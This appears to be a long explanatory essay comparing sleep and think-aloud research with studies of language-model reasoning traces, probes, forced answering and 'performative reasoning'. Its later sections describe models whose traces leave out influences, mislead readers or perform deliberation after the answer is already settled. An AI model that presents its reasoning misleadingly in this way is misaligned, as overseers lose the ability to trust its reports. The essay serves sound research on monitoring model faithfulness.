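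Without a record of the question, nobody would have doubted this report, because it is detailed and consistent and its sum matches the answer. The record shows that one word is wrong. The signal shows that he must have understood enough of the message during the dream to answer 4, but it cannot show when the error occurred, because "4 minus 0" and "4 plus 0" have the same answer. He may have misread the Morse letter for "minus" during the dream, or read it correctly and misremembered it later. If the question had been "4 minus 1", an answer of 3 would have suggested a later memory error, and an answer of 5 would have suggested a misreading in the dream.

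Another German participant answered "5 minus 2" correctly during REM sleep without any sign of lucidity. This was presumably the one correct response among the 379 controls. The participant dreamt of lying in the sleep laboratory and solving problems, and afterwards thought the problem had been "6 minus 3", but added, "I can only confidently remember the solution." Once again, the remembered problem is wrong but has the right answer. The participant seems to have kept the answer and rebuilt a question to fit it, which is the kind of reconstruction that Rosen suspects in dream reports generally. The researchers chose which two cases to describe, so these cases can't show how common this is.

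Not every mismatch fits that pattern. The American participant with the roaring in his ears thought he had heard three problems and answered 2 to each, but he had answered "8 minus 6" twice and not responded to the next two problems. The French participant recalled three questions from a round of five.

A record of both the question and the signal is most useful when the sleeper's waking report leaves something out. If a sleeper doesn't mention a question and gave no signal, they may never have heard it, or they may have heard it and failed to answer. If they answered correctly at the time, they took in the question, and forgetting becomes a much more likely explanation. Mallett and colleagues point out that the response may also have been automatic, in which case the sleeper never experienced the exchange. The signal is also a kind of report, made concurrently, but it carries very little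 information. An experimenter can learn from it that a dreamer worked out a sum, but not how it felt to do so.

### Steering a dream with sounds

Experimenters can also try to influence what a person dreams about. Mallett and colleagues describe several attempts. Pleasant smells during sleep made the emotions in dreams more positive, and unpleasant ones made them more negative. A smell that people had learned to associate with a cityscape led to more dreams of cities. People who played a virtual-reality flying game and later heard its sounds during sleep had more dreams related to the game over the following days. Success rates vary a good deal between and within studies.

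Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, combined this approach with signals from the dreamer. They recruited 20 people, nearly all frequent lucid dreamers, and gave them puzzles in the evening, each with its own 15-second soundtrack, until each participant had failed to solve four. At 4 am they woke the participants for about 20 minutes of training meant to bring on lucid dreams. They then chose half of the unsolved puzzles at random and played their soundtracks quietly during REM sleep. Participants who heard a soundtrack in a dream were to work on its puzzle and sniff rapidly at least twice to show they were doing so. A sensor at the nose recorded the sniffs.

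Over 35 nights, the participants gave 71 dream reports, which two raters coded without knowing which soundtracks had been playing. Puzzles whose soundtracks had played appeared in dreams significantly more often than the rest. They appeared in 24.6% of cases when the dream was lucid and 7.8% when it was not, so the sounds seem to have had some effect on ordinary dreams as well. The scoring probably exaggerates the difference between puzzles whose soundtracks played and those whose soundtracks did not. Konkoly and colleagues counted a puzzle as dreamt about if the sleeper either mentioned it afterwards or sniffed after its soundtrack, and a puzzle whose soundtrack never played could be counted only if the sleeper mentioned it.

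For six puzzles, the dreamer sniffed at the right moment but did not describe the puzzle on waking. One of these dreamers remembered finding puzzles on papers in a dresser, solving one and giving the signals, but not which puzzle it was. By the next morning, participants could solve four of the six, a higher rate than for puzzles they remembered dreaming about. Six puzzles are too few to support much, but something missing from a report may still have influenced what the person did later.

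There were also apparent errors in the other direction. Participants reported hearing the soundtracks of 15 puzzles that the experimenters had played and six that they had not. The reports of unplayed soundtracks could be mistakes made on waking, but the participants had heard every soundtrack many times that evening and may well have dreamt these from memory. The experimenters' log can't show which explanation is right, because it records only the sounds played in the bedroom.

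### Reading dreams from brain activity

In 1966, the dream researchers Calvin Hall and Robert Van de Castle imagined instruments that would let people watch a dream as it happened, so that nobody would need to ask for a report. Windt takes up this idea in discussing a study by Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep*. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, and worked in four steps:

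1. Three people repeatedly fell asleep in the scanner. The experimenters woke them after two or three minutes, asked what they had been seeing, and continued until each person had given about 200 visual reports.
2. The researchers picked out the words for objects and scenes and grouped them with a lexical database, so that "boy" and "man" both counted as "male". This gave about 20 categories per person.
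3. They showed the same people photographs from each category while they were awake, and trained a program to tell the categories apart from activity in the visual areas of the brain.
4. They ran the program on the scans from just before each awakening and compared its output with the report.

Horikawa and Kamitani's Japanese account of the same work, *睡眠中の脳活動パターンからの夢の内容の解読*, reports that the program identified which of two categories a dream contained significantly better than chance for 137 of 405 pairs. When it had to detect single categories, it succeeded for 18 of 60. At the usual 5% threshold, luck alone would produce about 20 pairs and three categories. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Figure Out What You See While You’re Dreaming* puts the accuracy at 60%, compared with 50% by chance in a choice between two categories. So the scans contained information about what people went on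 to report, but not nearly enough to replace the report. The match was best for activity in the last 15 seconds or so before waking, which is evidence that people were describing something recent and not inventing it afterwards.

The program learned from waking people looking at photographs, but the researchers used dream reports to choose which categories it could look for and to score its results. *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding*, a later study that reused the scans of two of the sleepers, included only categories that appeared in at least ten of a person's reports. Something that a person often dreamt about but never mentioned would have been excluded.

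Horikawa and Kamitani noticed that the program also gave high scores to categories related to the ones people had reported. They suggest that these objects may have been in the dream but gone unreported, which is something a recording should reveal. But related objects may also produce similar brain activity, in which case the program could score an object highly even if it wasn't in the dream. The reports aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

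In *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) tried to detect whether a person was dreaming at all. They recorded brain waves with 256 electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They woke 32 people a total of 233 times in one experiment, and seven trained people a total of 815 times in another. In both REM and non-REM sleep, slow brain waves of one to four cycles per second were weaker in a region at the back of the brain before people reported a dream than before they reported no experience.

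White dreams also followed weak slow waves in this region. Dreams with content differed from white dreams mainly in having more fast activity further forward. Siclari and colleagues conclude that the region at the back reflects having an experience, and that the frontal activity may be related to remembering it. If so, a recording could in principle distinguish a forgotten dream from no dream. But the argument rests partly on finding no significant difference in slow waves between white dreams and remembered ones, and they could have missed a small difference.

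The researchers then made real-time predictions for seven new participants. A computer monitored the region during non-REM sleep and triggered an awakening when activity crossed a threshold for dreaming or for no experience. Participants' reports on waking matched 33 of 36 predictions of dreaming and 21 of 26 predictions of no experience, an overall accuracy of 87%.

The 87% figure measures how often the computer's predictions agreed with the sleepers' reports. In three cases, the computer predicted a dream and the sleeper denied having one. These count as errors, but the sleeper may have had a dream and forgotten it. A wrong prediction of no dream could also have been counted as correct if the sleeper had forgotten the dream.

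In a stricter test, *The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020), one team collected one-minute EEG recordings of non-REM sleep from nine people, 27 from before reports of dreaming and 27 from before reports of no dreaming. A second team, who did not know which were which, tried to sort the recordings by the strength of different brain waves. They never did significantly better than chance in five attempts, even though they got more information each time about how the recordings belonged together.

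The commentary *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* takes this as further evidence that findings from serial awakenings are unreliable, and notes that other studies since 2017 have replicated Siclari and colleagues only in part or not at all. That may be too harsh, because 54 recordings is a small sample, the team had no labelled examples from these sleepers to learn from, and the dreams were all simple and static. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, have since pooled 20 datasets with 505 participants and 2,643 awakenings, and found that EEG features do predict whether people report an experience. The signal is probably real but weaker and less consistent than 87% suggests. Wong and colleagues still treat the verbal report as the gold standard, with the signals of lucid dreamers as a rare exception.

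Those signals offer a partial solution. The researchers who ran the 2021 dialogues suggest combining them with neural decoding to compare brain activity with what a dreamer indicates at the time, instead of what they recall later. For now this would work only for lucid dreamers.

Researchers who train a probe on a language model's activations to predict its final answer are in a better position, because they can check the prediction against the answer itself, which is recorded regardless of what the model later says about it. A probe for something that leaves no such record, such as whether the model noticed a particular remark, needs labels from another source. If those labels come from the model's own account, the probe has the same problem as the dream decoder.

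## Thinking aloud, explaining afterwards, and where a model's trace fits

A dreamer can send only a few signals, but someone solving a puzzle while awake can talk throughout. Psychologists can therefore compare what people say during a task with what they say afterwards, and check both against what they did. In some ways these studies are a better guide to reasoning traces than dream research, because a trace also consists of ordinary sentences produced during the task.

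### What people can report about their thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report only what they paid attention to at the time. In their account, that information stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items, and some of it passes into long-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head may at some point hold 315, the product of 7 and 45, in short-term memory and can report it. Adding 3 and 4 gives them no intermediate step to report, because they remember that the answer is 7. Practice also reduces what people can report, because they carry out an automatic skill without holding each step in short-term memory.

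Whether reporting a thought changes it depends on how much extra work the report takes. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels:

- At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. This should neither change nor slow their thinking.
- At Level 2, they put something else into words, such as a mental image. This may slow them down but should leave the steps the same.
- At Level 3, they explain, select or infer. Someone who has to give a reason for every move must consider things they would otherwise have ignored, and this can change the steps themselves.

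Ordinary thinking aloud involves only Levels 1 and 2, and most evidence suggests that it does little harm. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. The talkers solved about as many problems as the silent group but took roughly 50% longer. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* reports that a 2011 analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour.

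*Scaling up the think-aloud method* also describes an experiment with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. The experimenters asked 640 people to think aloud and 60 to play as usual. On the same problems, the people thinking aloud succeeded in 49% of trials and the others in 53%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those thinking aloud took about seven seconds longer on average, but both groups found the same problems hard. The experimenters discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task. The players were presumably still thinking about the numbers in those trials, so even a concurrent report can leave out nearly all of a person's thinking.

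Explaining has a larger effect. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for each move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found the same improvement when people gave their reasons silently, so the search for reasons seems to matter more than the talking. Because asking for reasons can change how people perform, interviewers who use the think-aloud method say almost nothing. When Reinhart, Evans and colleagues (2021) tested statistics questions on students in *Think-aloud interviews*, the interviewer only reminded students to keep talking, and saved any request for clarification until the end.

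Delay causes a different problem, because people can lose the contents of short-term memory within seconds when their attention shifts. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item in long-term memory takes 8 to 10 seconds, so many passing thoughts are never stored there. A person who can't remember a thought can still infer what it must have been, and may mistake the inference for a memory. In one study, a boy learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. He said he did not know how the winning and losing patterns differed, but when the experimenters pressed him, he gave an incorrect description.

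People may also remember a gradual process as a sudden one. Durkin recorded people thinking aloud as they solved block puzzles. Some felt that the answer had come to them suddenly, but the recordings always showed the steps leading up to it.

The wording of a question can also lead people to infer an answer rather than recall it. Someone who answers yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" may only be agreeing that it sounds sensible. An unprompted mention of X is better evidence. Ericsson and Simon also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's rule that a think-aloud record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", so an omission is weak evidence that a thought didn't occur.

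These reports can contain information that behaviour alone does not reveal. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, had a language model write small programs to predict how each of 72 people would choose between risky options. On average, the programs fitted new choices better when the language model had also read what the person said while choosing. However, the fit improved for only about 60% of the individuals, and a report can improve predictions without being right about every step.

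### Nisbett and Wilson's case against explanations

Three years before Ericsson and Simon's paper, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) were more pessimistic. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that when asked for a reason, people name whatever cause seems plausible.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning pairs such as "ocean–moon" made them about twice as likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such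 cues, the average rate of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. When asked why they gave those answers, the students said things like "My mother uses Tide", although nearly all could still recall the word pairs.

People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an emotional scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

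Nisbett and Bellows's experiment is the most useful one for judging language models. Participants read a long file about a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, and measured how much each one changed participants' ratings of her. They then asked participants how much each detail had influenced them, and asked people who had not seen the file to guess.

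For ratings of her intelligence, the participants' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Ferrara applies the same standard to models, using a second copy of the model as the outsider. Critics have since objected to the statistical tests in the counsellor experiment, and a reanalysis found signs that participants had some access to their own processes.

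Ericsson and Simon's main reply was that these studies asked people for information they never had in memory. A participant in one group cannot remember why they behaved differently from another group, because they never made that comparison. By the same reasoning, a shopper may remember looking at each pair of stockings but cannot observe a tendency that shows up only across dozens of shoppers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the stocking study is about the causes of a decision, while introspection is about the process of deciding.

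The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, which is most of what Ericsson and Simon want to use. They also say they have not shown that accurate reports of a process are impossible. Such reports might require a procedure such as "interrupting a process at the very moment it was occurring", which they thought too artificial to tell us much about everyday life.

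The reply successfully defends thinking aloud, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether the user's remark led a model to answer Saturn. That question is about a cause, and to answer it the model would need information about what it would have said without the remark. It has no record of that, just as the shopper has no memory of seeing the stockings in a different order.

### Choice blindness

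Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants picked the face they found more attractive from pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used a magician's trick to hand over the face they had rejected.

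University of Central Florida's *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that the 120 participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once. In about another 10%, they first justified the wrong face and later said they suspected something. In the remaining swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. According to the British Psychological Society, their explanations did not differ from those for real choices in emotional engagement, detail or confidence.

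*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method avoids a weakness of the earlier studies, in which a shopper who praised the knit of the stockings may have been partly right, since position was probably not the only influence. When someone explains why they chose a face they did not choose, the explanation cannot be an accurate memory of the choice.

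Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap and were too polite to say so. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on the faces being too alike for the choice to matter. When the same group repeated the trick with tastes and smells, participants detected no more than half of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

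A better objection is that the trick creates the error it measures. People holding a photograph have good reason to believe they chose it, so they look at it and describe what is attractive about it. This shows that people can explain a choice convincingly without remembering it, but not that they do so when nobody has swapped the photographs. The similarity between explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs does make that more plausible.

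A model that explains its answer is in much the same position as the person with the photograph, because the answer is in front of it in the conversation. Researchers can perform the same trick by inserting an answer the model did not produce into its turn.

### Matching the methods

Most of the sleep methods have a rough counterpart in research on language models.

| Sleep method | Model method | What the two have in common |
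|---|---|---|
| Timed awakening | Forced answering: the experimenter cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once | An interruption at a moment the experimenter chooses |
| Brain recording | Probe on the activations | A measurement during the process that requires no report |
| Signal from a lucid dreamer | Reasoning trace | Output from the subject while the process is going on |
| Morning dream report | Post-hoc explanation | An account in words after the process has ended |
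| Sound, light or touch during sleep | Planted hint or injected concept | An influence that the experimenter controls |

Forced answering, unlike waking a sleeper, need not disturb the process being studied. The experimenter can copy a half-finished trace, force an answer from the copy and let the original continue. The experimenter can do this a hundred times, whereas a dozen awakenings break up a night's sleep. The method is also very close to the test that Nisbett and Wilson considered too artificial.

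But forced answering yields much less information than waking a sleeper. A sleeper can describe a scene, or report having had a dream and forgotten it, while the model can give only an answer and has to give one even if it was not close to a decision. The method is therefore closer to Dement and Kleitman's question about whether a dream had lasted 5 or 15 minutes than to "What was going through your mind?" The experimenter can partly correct for guessing by checking how much probability the model gives each possible answer.

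Probes correspond fairly well to brain recordings, and both depend on the labels used to train the decoder. The main difference is that scalp recordings are less precise, because the electrodes pick up only the combined activity of huge numbers of cells.

A planted hint is like a sound in a sleeper's bedroom, since it reaches the model through its normal input. But the hint stays in the conversation, so the model can reread it when reporting what happened, whereas a sleeper cannot replay the sound. Concept injection is more like stimulating the brain, because it changes the model's activations directly. The injected concept does not appear in the text, so a correct report of it is harder to explain as rereading.

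The experimenter can also measure the effect of a hint more directly than the effect of a sound, by running the same question many times both with and without the hint.

### A trace is part of the computation

The weakest match in the table is between a model's trace and a lucid dreamer's signal. The trace becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, whereas a dreamer who has worked out a sum would still have the answer if the electrodes failed to record the signal. A morning report has even less influence on the dream, because the dream is over.

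Thinking aloud is a closer comparison, but it also fails on this point. Psychologists trust the method largely because people perform about as well when thinking aloud as when working in silence. Developers have models write traces because the models then perform better, at least on hard problems. A trace therefore fails, by design, the test that makes thinking aloud good evidence of a person's ordinary thinking. It is more like the working someone writes down during long multiplication.

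Levy and colleagues develop this idea by calling the trace the *state* of a computation, meaning the information that one step leaves for the next. Unlike a log of what has happened, a state needs to contain only what is useful for continuing. Different computations could also leave the same state, so a reader cannot tell from the text which one produced it.

As in the whiteboard analogy, a trace's text can be incomplete and easy to misread. For example, a program could calculate a sequence two numbers at a time and write down only the second of each pair. When a trace contains "I need to reconsider this approach", the model may be about to reconsider, or the phrase may affect later steps in some way unrelated to its meaning.

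Levy and colleagues go too far when they say without qualification that traces are not faithful explanations. The studies they cite find traces that leave out important influences or mislead the reader, which shows that traces are often unfaithful but not that they always are. A text can also be a state and a description at once. In long multiplication, 315 is both a number the person needs for the next step and an accurate report of the result of 7 times 45. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human writing may incline models to use words with their ordinary meanings. They do establish that a trace can be essential to the answer without describing how the model reached it.

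They also point out that the two roles conflict. A person thinking aloud has a memory separate from their speech, but a model describing its computation in the trace has to use the same text to carry the computation forward, and the words that would help it most may not be the clearest to a reader. The Tower of Hanoi experiments also suggest that asking a model to justify each step might make its reasoning more orderly, but the trace would then be a poor guide to how the model reasons without being asked to justify itself.

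Because a model reads its own trace, experimenters can change a sentence in it and see whether the answer changes, a test they can't run on a dream by editing the report.

### Delay and training

A model keeps its transcript and stored activations unless the system removes them, so if nothing else changes, it has exactly the same information whether it is questioned immediately or an hour later. Delay could still matter indirectly. If a system deletes the trace before the user's next message, the model loses its best source of information about its earlier reasoning, and a long conversation in between may make earlier material harder to use.

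In *I see an IC*, Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 41 people as they worked out how to operate simulated electronic circuits. Twenty thought aloud during the task. The other 21 worked silently, then talked while watching a recording of their session that showed where they had looked. The retrospective reports gave the researchers more material, but only the concurrent reports could be matched to eye movements as they happened.

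A recording helps people remember, but it also gives them something new to interpret. Someone who sees in a recording that their eyes rested on one part of a circuit may remember why, or may think of a plausible reason on the spot. A model that rereads its trace can also think of a plausible reason without remembering the actual one. Keeping the record available prevents errors caused by forgetting, but the person or model may still infer the wrong reason.

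The more basic problem is whether a model can access its own activations. Ericsson and Simon can say roughly which thoughts people can report, because they have a theory of attention and short-term memory. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of which activations a model can put into words. Even if all the activations from the moment of the decision are still stored, the model may be unable to use them when it explains itself.

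Training adds a difficulty that human studies hardly have. Sleep researchers train participants to report more accurately, but developers often reward a model only for its final answer. Levy and colleagues note that this leaves the trace free to take any form that helps the model reach that answer. They cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant traces still answered correctly.

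Training can also make a model's text sound more carefully reasoned than the process that produced it. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared 630 remarks by chemistry students with GPT-4.1's attempts to continue them in a student's voice. The model's versions were longer and more coherent. After a student said only "Two atoms", it began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step," and set out a multi-step solution. Borchers and colleagues suspect that models learn this style from the polished solutions in their training data. GPT-4.1 was imitating a student, not solving a problem of its own, so this is only indirect evidence about reasoning traces. But it is a good reason not to treat an orderly trace as a sign that the model reasoned that way.

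### Which sleep principles carry over

Under Windt's principle of temporal proximity, a dream report is better when it comes sooner because the memory is fresher. This needs restating for a model, because elapsed time matters much less than whether a sentence comes before or after the model has settled on its answer. An explanation written much later could in principle be more accurate than the trace if it drew on activations from the moment of the decision.

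The caution about omissions applies to models almost unchanged, since a trace that never mentions the user's remark is as ambiguous as a report of no dream. Duncker's more optimistic claim, that a record is fairly reliable about what it does contain, is harder to apply. A person who names a subgoal unprompted probably had it in mind. A model that writes about flattening certainly has those words available from then on, but it may not use them to choose the answer.

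Asking open questions is still sensible. "Did my remark influence you?" reveals which cause the user has in mind, and a model can agree or disagree without using any information about its own computation. Even when the user asks "Why did you choose Saturn?", the model can see the transcript, so its reply still has to be more accurate than a guess by an outsider who reads the same transcript.

The most useful principle from sleep research is to check a report against evidence that does not depend on it. In Konkoly and colleagues' experiment, the record of the question revealed the dreamer's error about "4 plus 0". Researchers who study AI models have more and stronger checks, because they can record activations, edit the trace and repeat the question without the suspected influence.

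## Reading the answer from activations during reasoning

Researchers can try to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it is still writing its trace. If they succeed long before the text favours any answer, the model may have chosen its answer early, and the later text may have had little effect on the choice. *Performative reasoning* is text that reads as deliberation although the model has already settled on an answer internally. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

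They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps of reasoning. They compared how well a probe, a forced answer and a second model reading only the text predicted the final choice at points throughout each trace.

### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues trained the probe in four steps:

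1. They let the model answer each MMLU-Redux question in full and saved its activations at every layer for every token.
2. They labelled each trace with the option the model finally chose, right or wrong.
3. They cut the traces at random points, so that the probe had to cope with traces of any length.
4. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict the label from the activations up to the cut.

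They then tested the probes on 528 MMLU-Redux questions and 157 GPQA-Diamond questions that the probes had not seen.

A simple linear probe, which looks at one token's activations at a time, failed. For R1 on MMLU-Redux it was right 31.85% of the time, when chance was about 28%. An *attention probe* was right 87.98% of the time. It takes a weighted average of the activations of all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, with $h_i$ for the activations at token $i$, it computes

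$$z_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

and predicts the answer from $z_t$. Training adjusts $q$, which determines how much each token counts. The linear probe probably failed because the model doesn't carry its answer at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens where the information is.

Forced answering needs no training. The experimenter cuts the trace short, then adds the marker that ends the reasoning and the start of an answer, so that the next token should be a letter. The probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D show which option it would choose at that point and how strongly it favors that option.

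The text reader was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received the question, the options and the trace so far, and had to predict which option the first model would choose. It was told not to solve the question itself, not to treat discussion of an option as a preference for it, and to answer "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

Under these instructions, the reader was not allowed to work out the answer itself, so a gap between the probe and the reader shows only that the text has not yet disclosed the answer. On an easy question, any capable model could predict R1's answer by working out the right one, so the gap is not evidence that R1 reached its answer by a hidden route that an outsider could not guess.

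### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved at similar rates, especially for R1. To quantify the difference, Boppana and colleagues divided the traces into bins of 5% of their length, smoothed the accuracy curves and compared their slopes. The *performativity rate* is the average of

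$$|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}|$$

over the bins, where each $\Delta$ is the slope of an accuracy curve. A rate near zero means that new text improves both predictions about equally. A high rate on MMLU-Redux means that the reader keeps learning from the text while the probe, which had the answer early, gains little.

| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
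|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares slopes, so a value of 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the text is performative. It would be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the reader by a constant amount. GPT-OSS still had a rate of 0.227 on the harder questions, so difficulty reduces performative reasoning but does not always remove it.

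Part of the contrast could come from the probes, which were trained only on MMLU-Redux. Their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 67.77% for R1 and 50.74% for GPT-OSS, and a weaker probe would miss some early answers. But forced answering, which requires no training, shows the same contrast, so the probes can't fully explain it.

Two of R1's MMLU-Redux traces illustrate the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned option B a probability of more than 90% as soon as the prompt ended, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's probability for the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

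Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained on R1's output. For the smallest, the probe began near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had similar curves, and the probe found the answer earliest in the full R1, which has 671 billion. The smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and reader early in the trace, probably because a larger model has already learned more of the answers, which makes the same questions easier for it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because the smaller models were trained from a different base than R1, and the probes for two of them worked at some layers and failed at others.

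### Backtracking and stopping early

Traces often contain phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", which would be especially misleading if the model had already settled on its answer. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every point where the reasoning model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. Those traces had 0.020 such points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

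Boppana and colleagues infer that these turns are genuine when they appear. The figures support only the weaker claim that the turns are about twice as common when the model is less certain. Even traces in which the R1 probe's readings stayed steady contained about one turn every 50 steps, so either some of those turns were performative or the probe failed to detect some uncertainty.

The timing was also inconsistent. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and the results changed with the sizes of the window and the shift. A particular "Wait" is therefore poor evidence that the answer has just changed.

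*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such phrases depend on the model's confidence even when the answer stays the same. The study examined three models with 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. In 84% to 89% of traces, the models proposed only one answer, but they proposed it five to nine times on average. The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence after each proposal, and subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ones. When they added the resulting vector partway through a trace, the model made about four fewer further proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and accuracy changed little either way. A probe that tracks only the answer would show no change during this rechecking and would miss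 any change in the model's confidence.

If the answer is settled early, a system could stop the trace and save computation. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens, also with 97% of the accuracy. Their abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at other thresholds. The GPQA-Diamond result is surprising given a performativity rate of 0.012, and it shows that part of a trace can be unnecessary even when the rate is low.

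### An example with 20 steps

Suppose a model writes 20 steps on the planet question after the user says they are fairly sure the answer is Saturn. The table gives invented probabilities for Saturn from the probe and the forced answer, along with the text reader's prediction. In the steps left out, each reading stays close to its value in the row above.

| Step | What the trace has just said | Probe | Forced answer | Text reader |
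|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.62 | 0.48 | N/A |
| 2 | The options include rocky and giant planets | 0.80 | 0.66 | N/A |
| 4 | Giant planets spin faster | 0.93 | 0.81 | N/A |
| 7 | Fast rotation flattens a planet | 0.95 | 0.92 | N/A |
| 11 | Jupiter is the largest, so it might be Jupiter | 0.94 | 0.35 | N/A |
| 12 | Flattening is a better guide than size | 0.96 | 0.93 | N/A |
| 16 | Saturn is the most flattened, so it is Saturn | 0.98 | 0.97 | Saturn |
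| 20 | The answer is Saturn | 0.99 | 0.99 | Saturn |

With a threshold of 0.9, the probe is confident at step 4 and the text reader has an answer at step 16. The gap is 12 steps, or 60% of the trace. The forced answer passes 0.9 at step 7. It drops at step 11, when the model would have answered Jupiter, and recovers at step 12.

The *commitment point* is the place in a trace from which an observer can predict the final answer with high confidence. In this example, its location depends on the rule used to find it. If the first forced answer above 0.9 counts, the model commits at step 7 and writes 13 more steps. If the forced answer must also stay above 0.9, the model commits at step 12 and writes 8 more. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, look only at which answer is most likely, and smooth away changes that last a step or two. If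 Saturn was the most likely answer from the start, their method would find no change, and all 20 steps would come after the decision. *Drop the Act* (2026) instead uses the point at which a forced answer is correct. Here that is step 11, where the model briefly gives the correct answer, Jupiter, before eventually answering Saturn.

The drop at step 11 has two plausible explanations. The model may have been reconsidering, or the interruption may have come just after the word "Jupiter" and made that answer temporarily more likely. The probe's steadiness is probably only weak evidence for the second explanation, because a probe trained to predict final answers also learns to ignore doubts that don't change them, and so would probably look much the same in both cases.

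The three readings don't show why the model leaned towards Saturn before it wrote anything. If removing the user's remark lowered the probe's first reading from 0.62 to 0.25, the remark would explain much of the early preference.

### Where the commitment point falls

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence, $p_i$. They placed the commitment point at the sentence with the largest increase:

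$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

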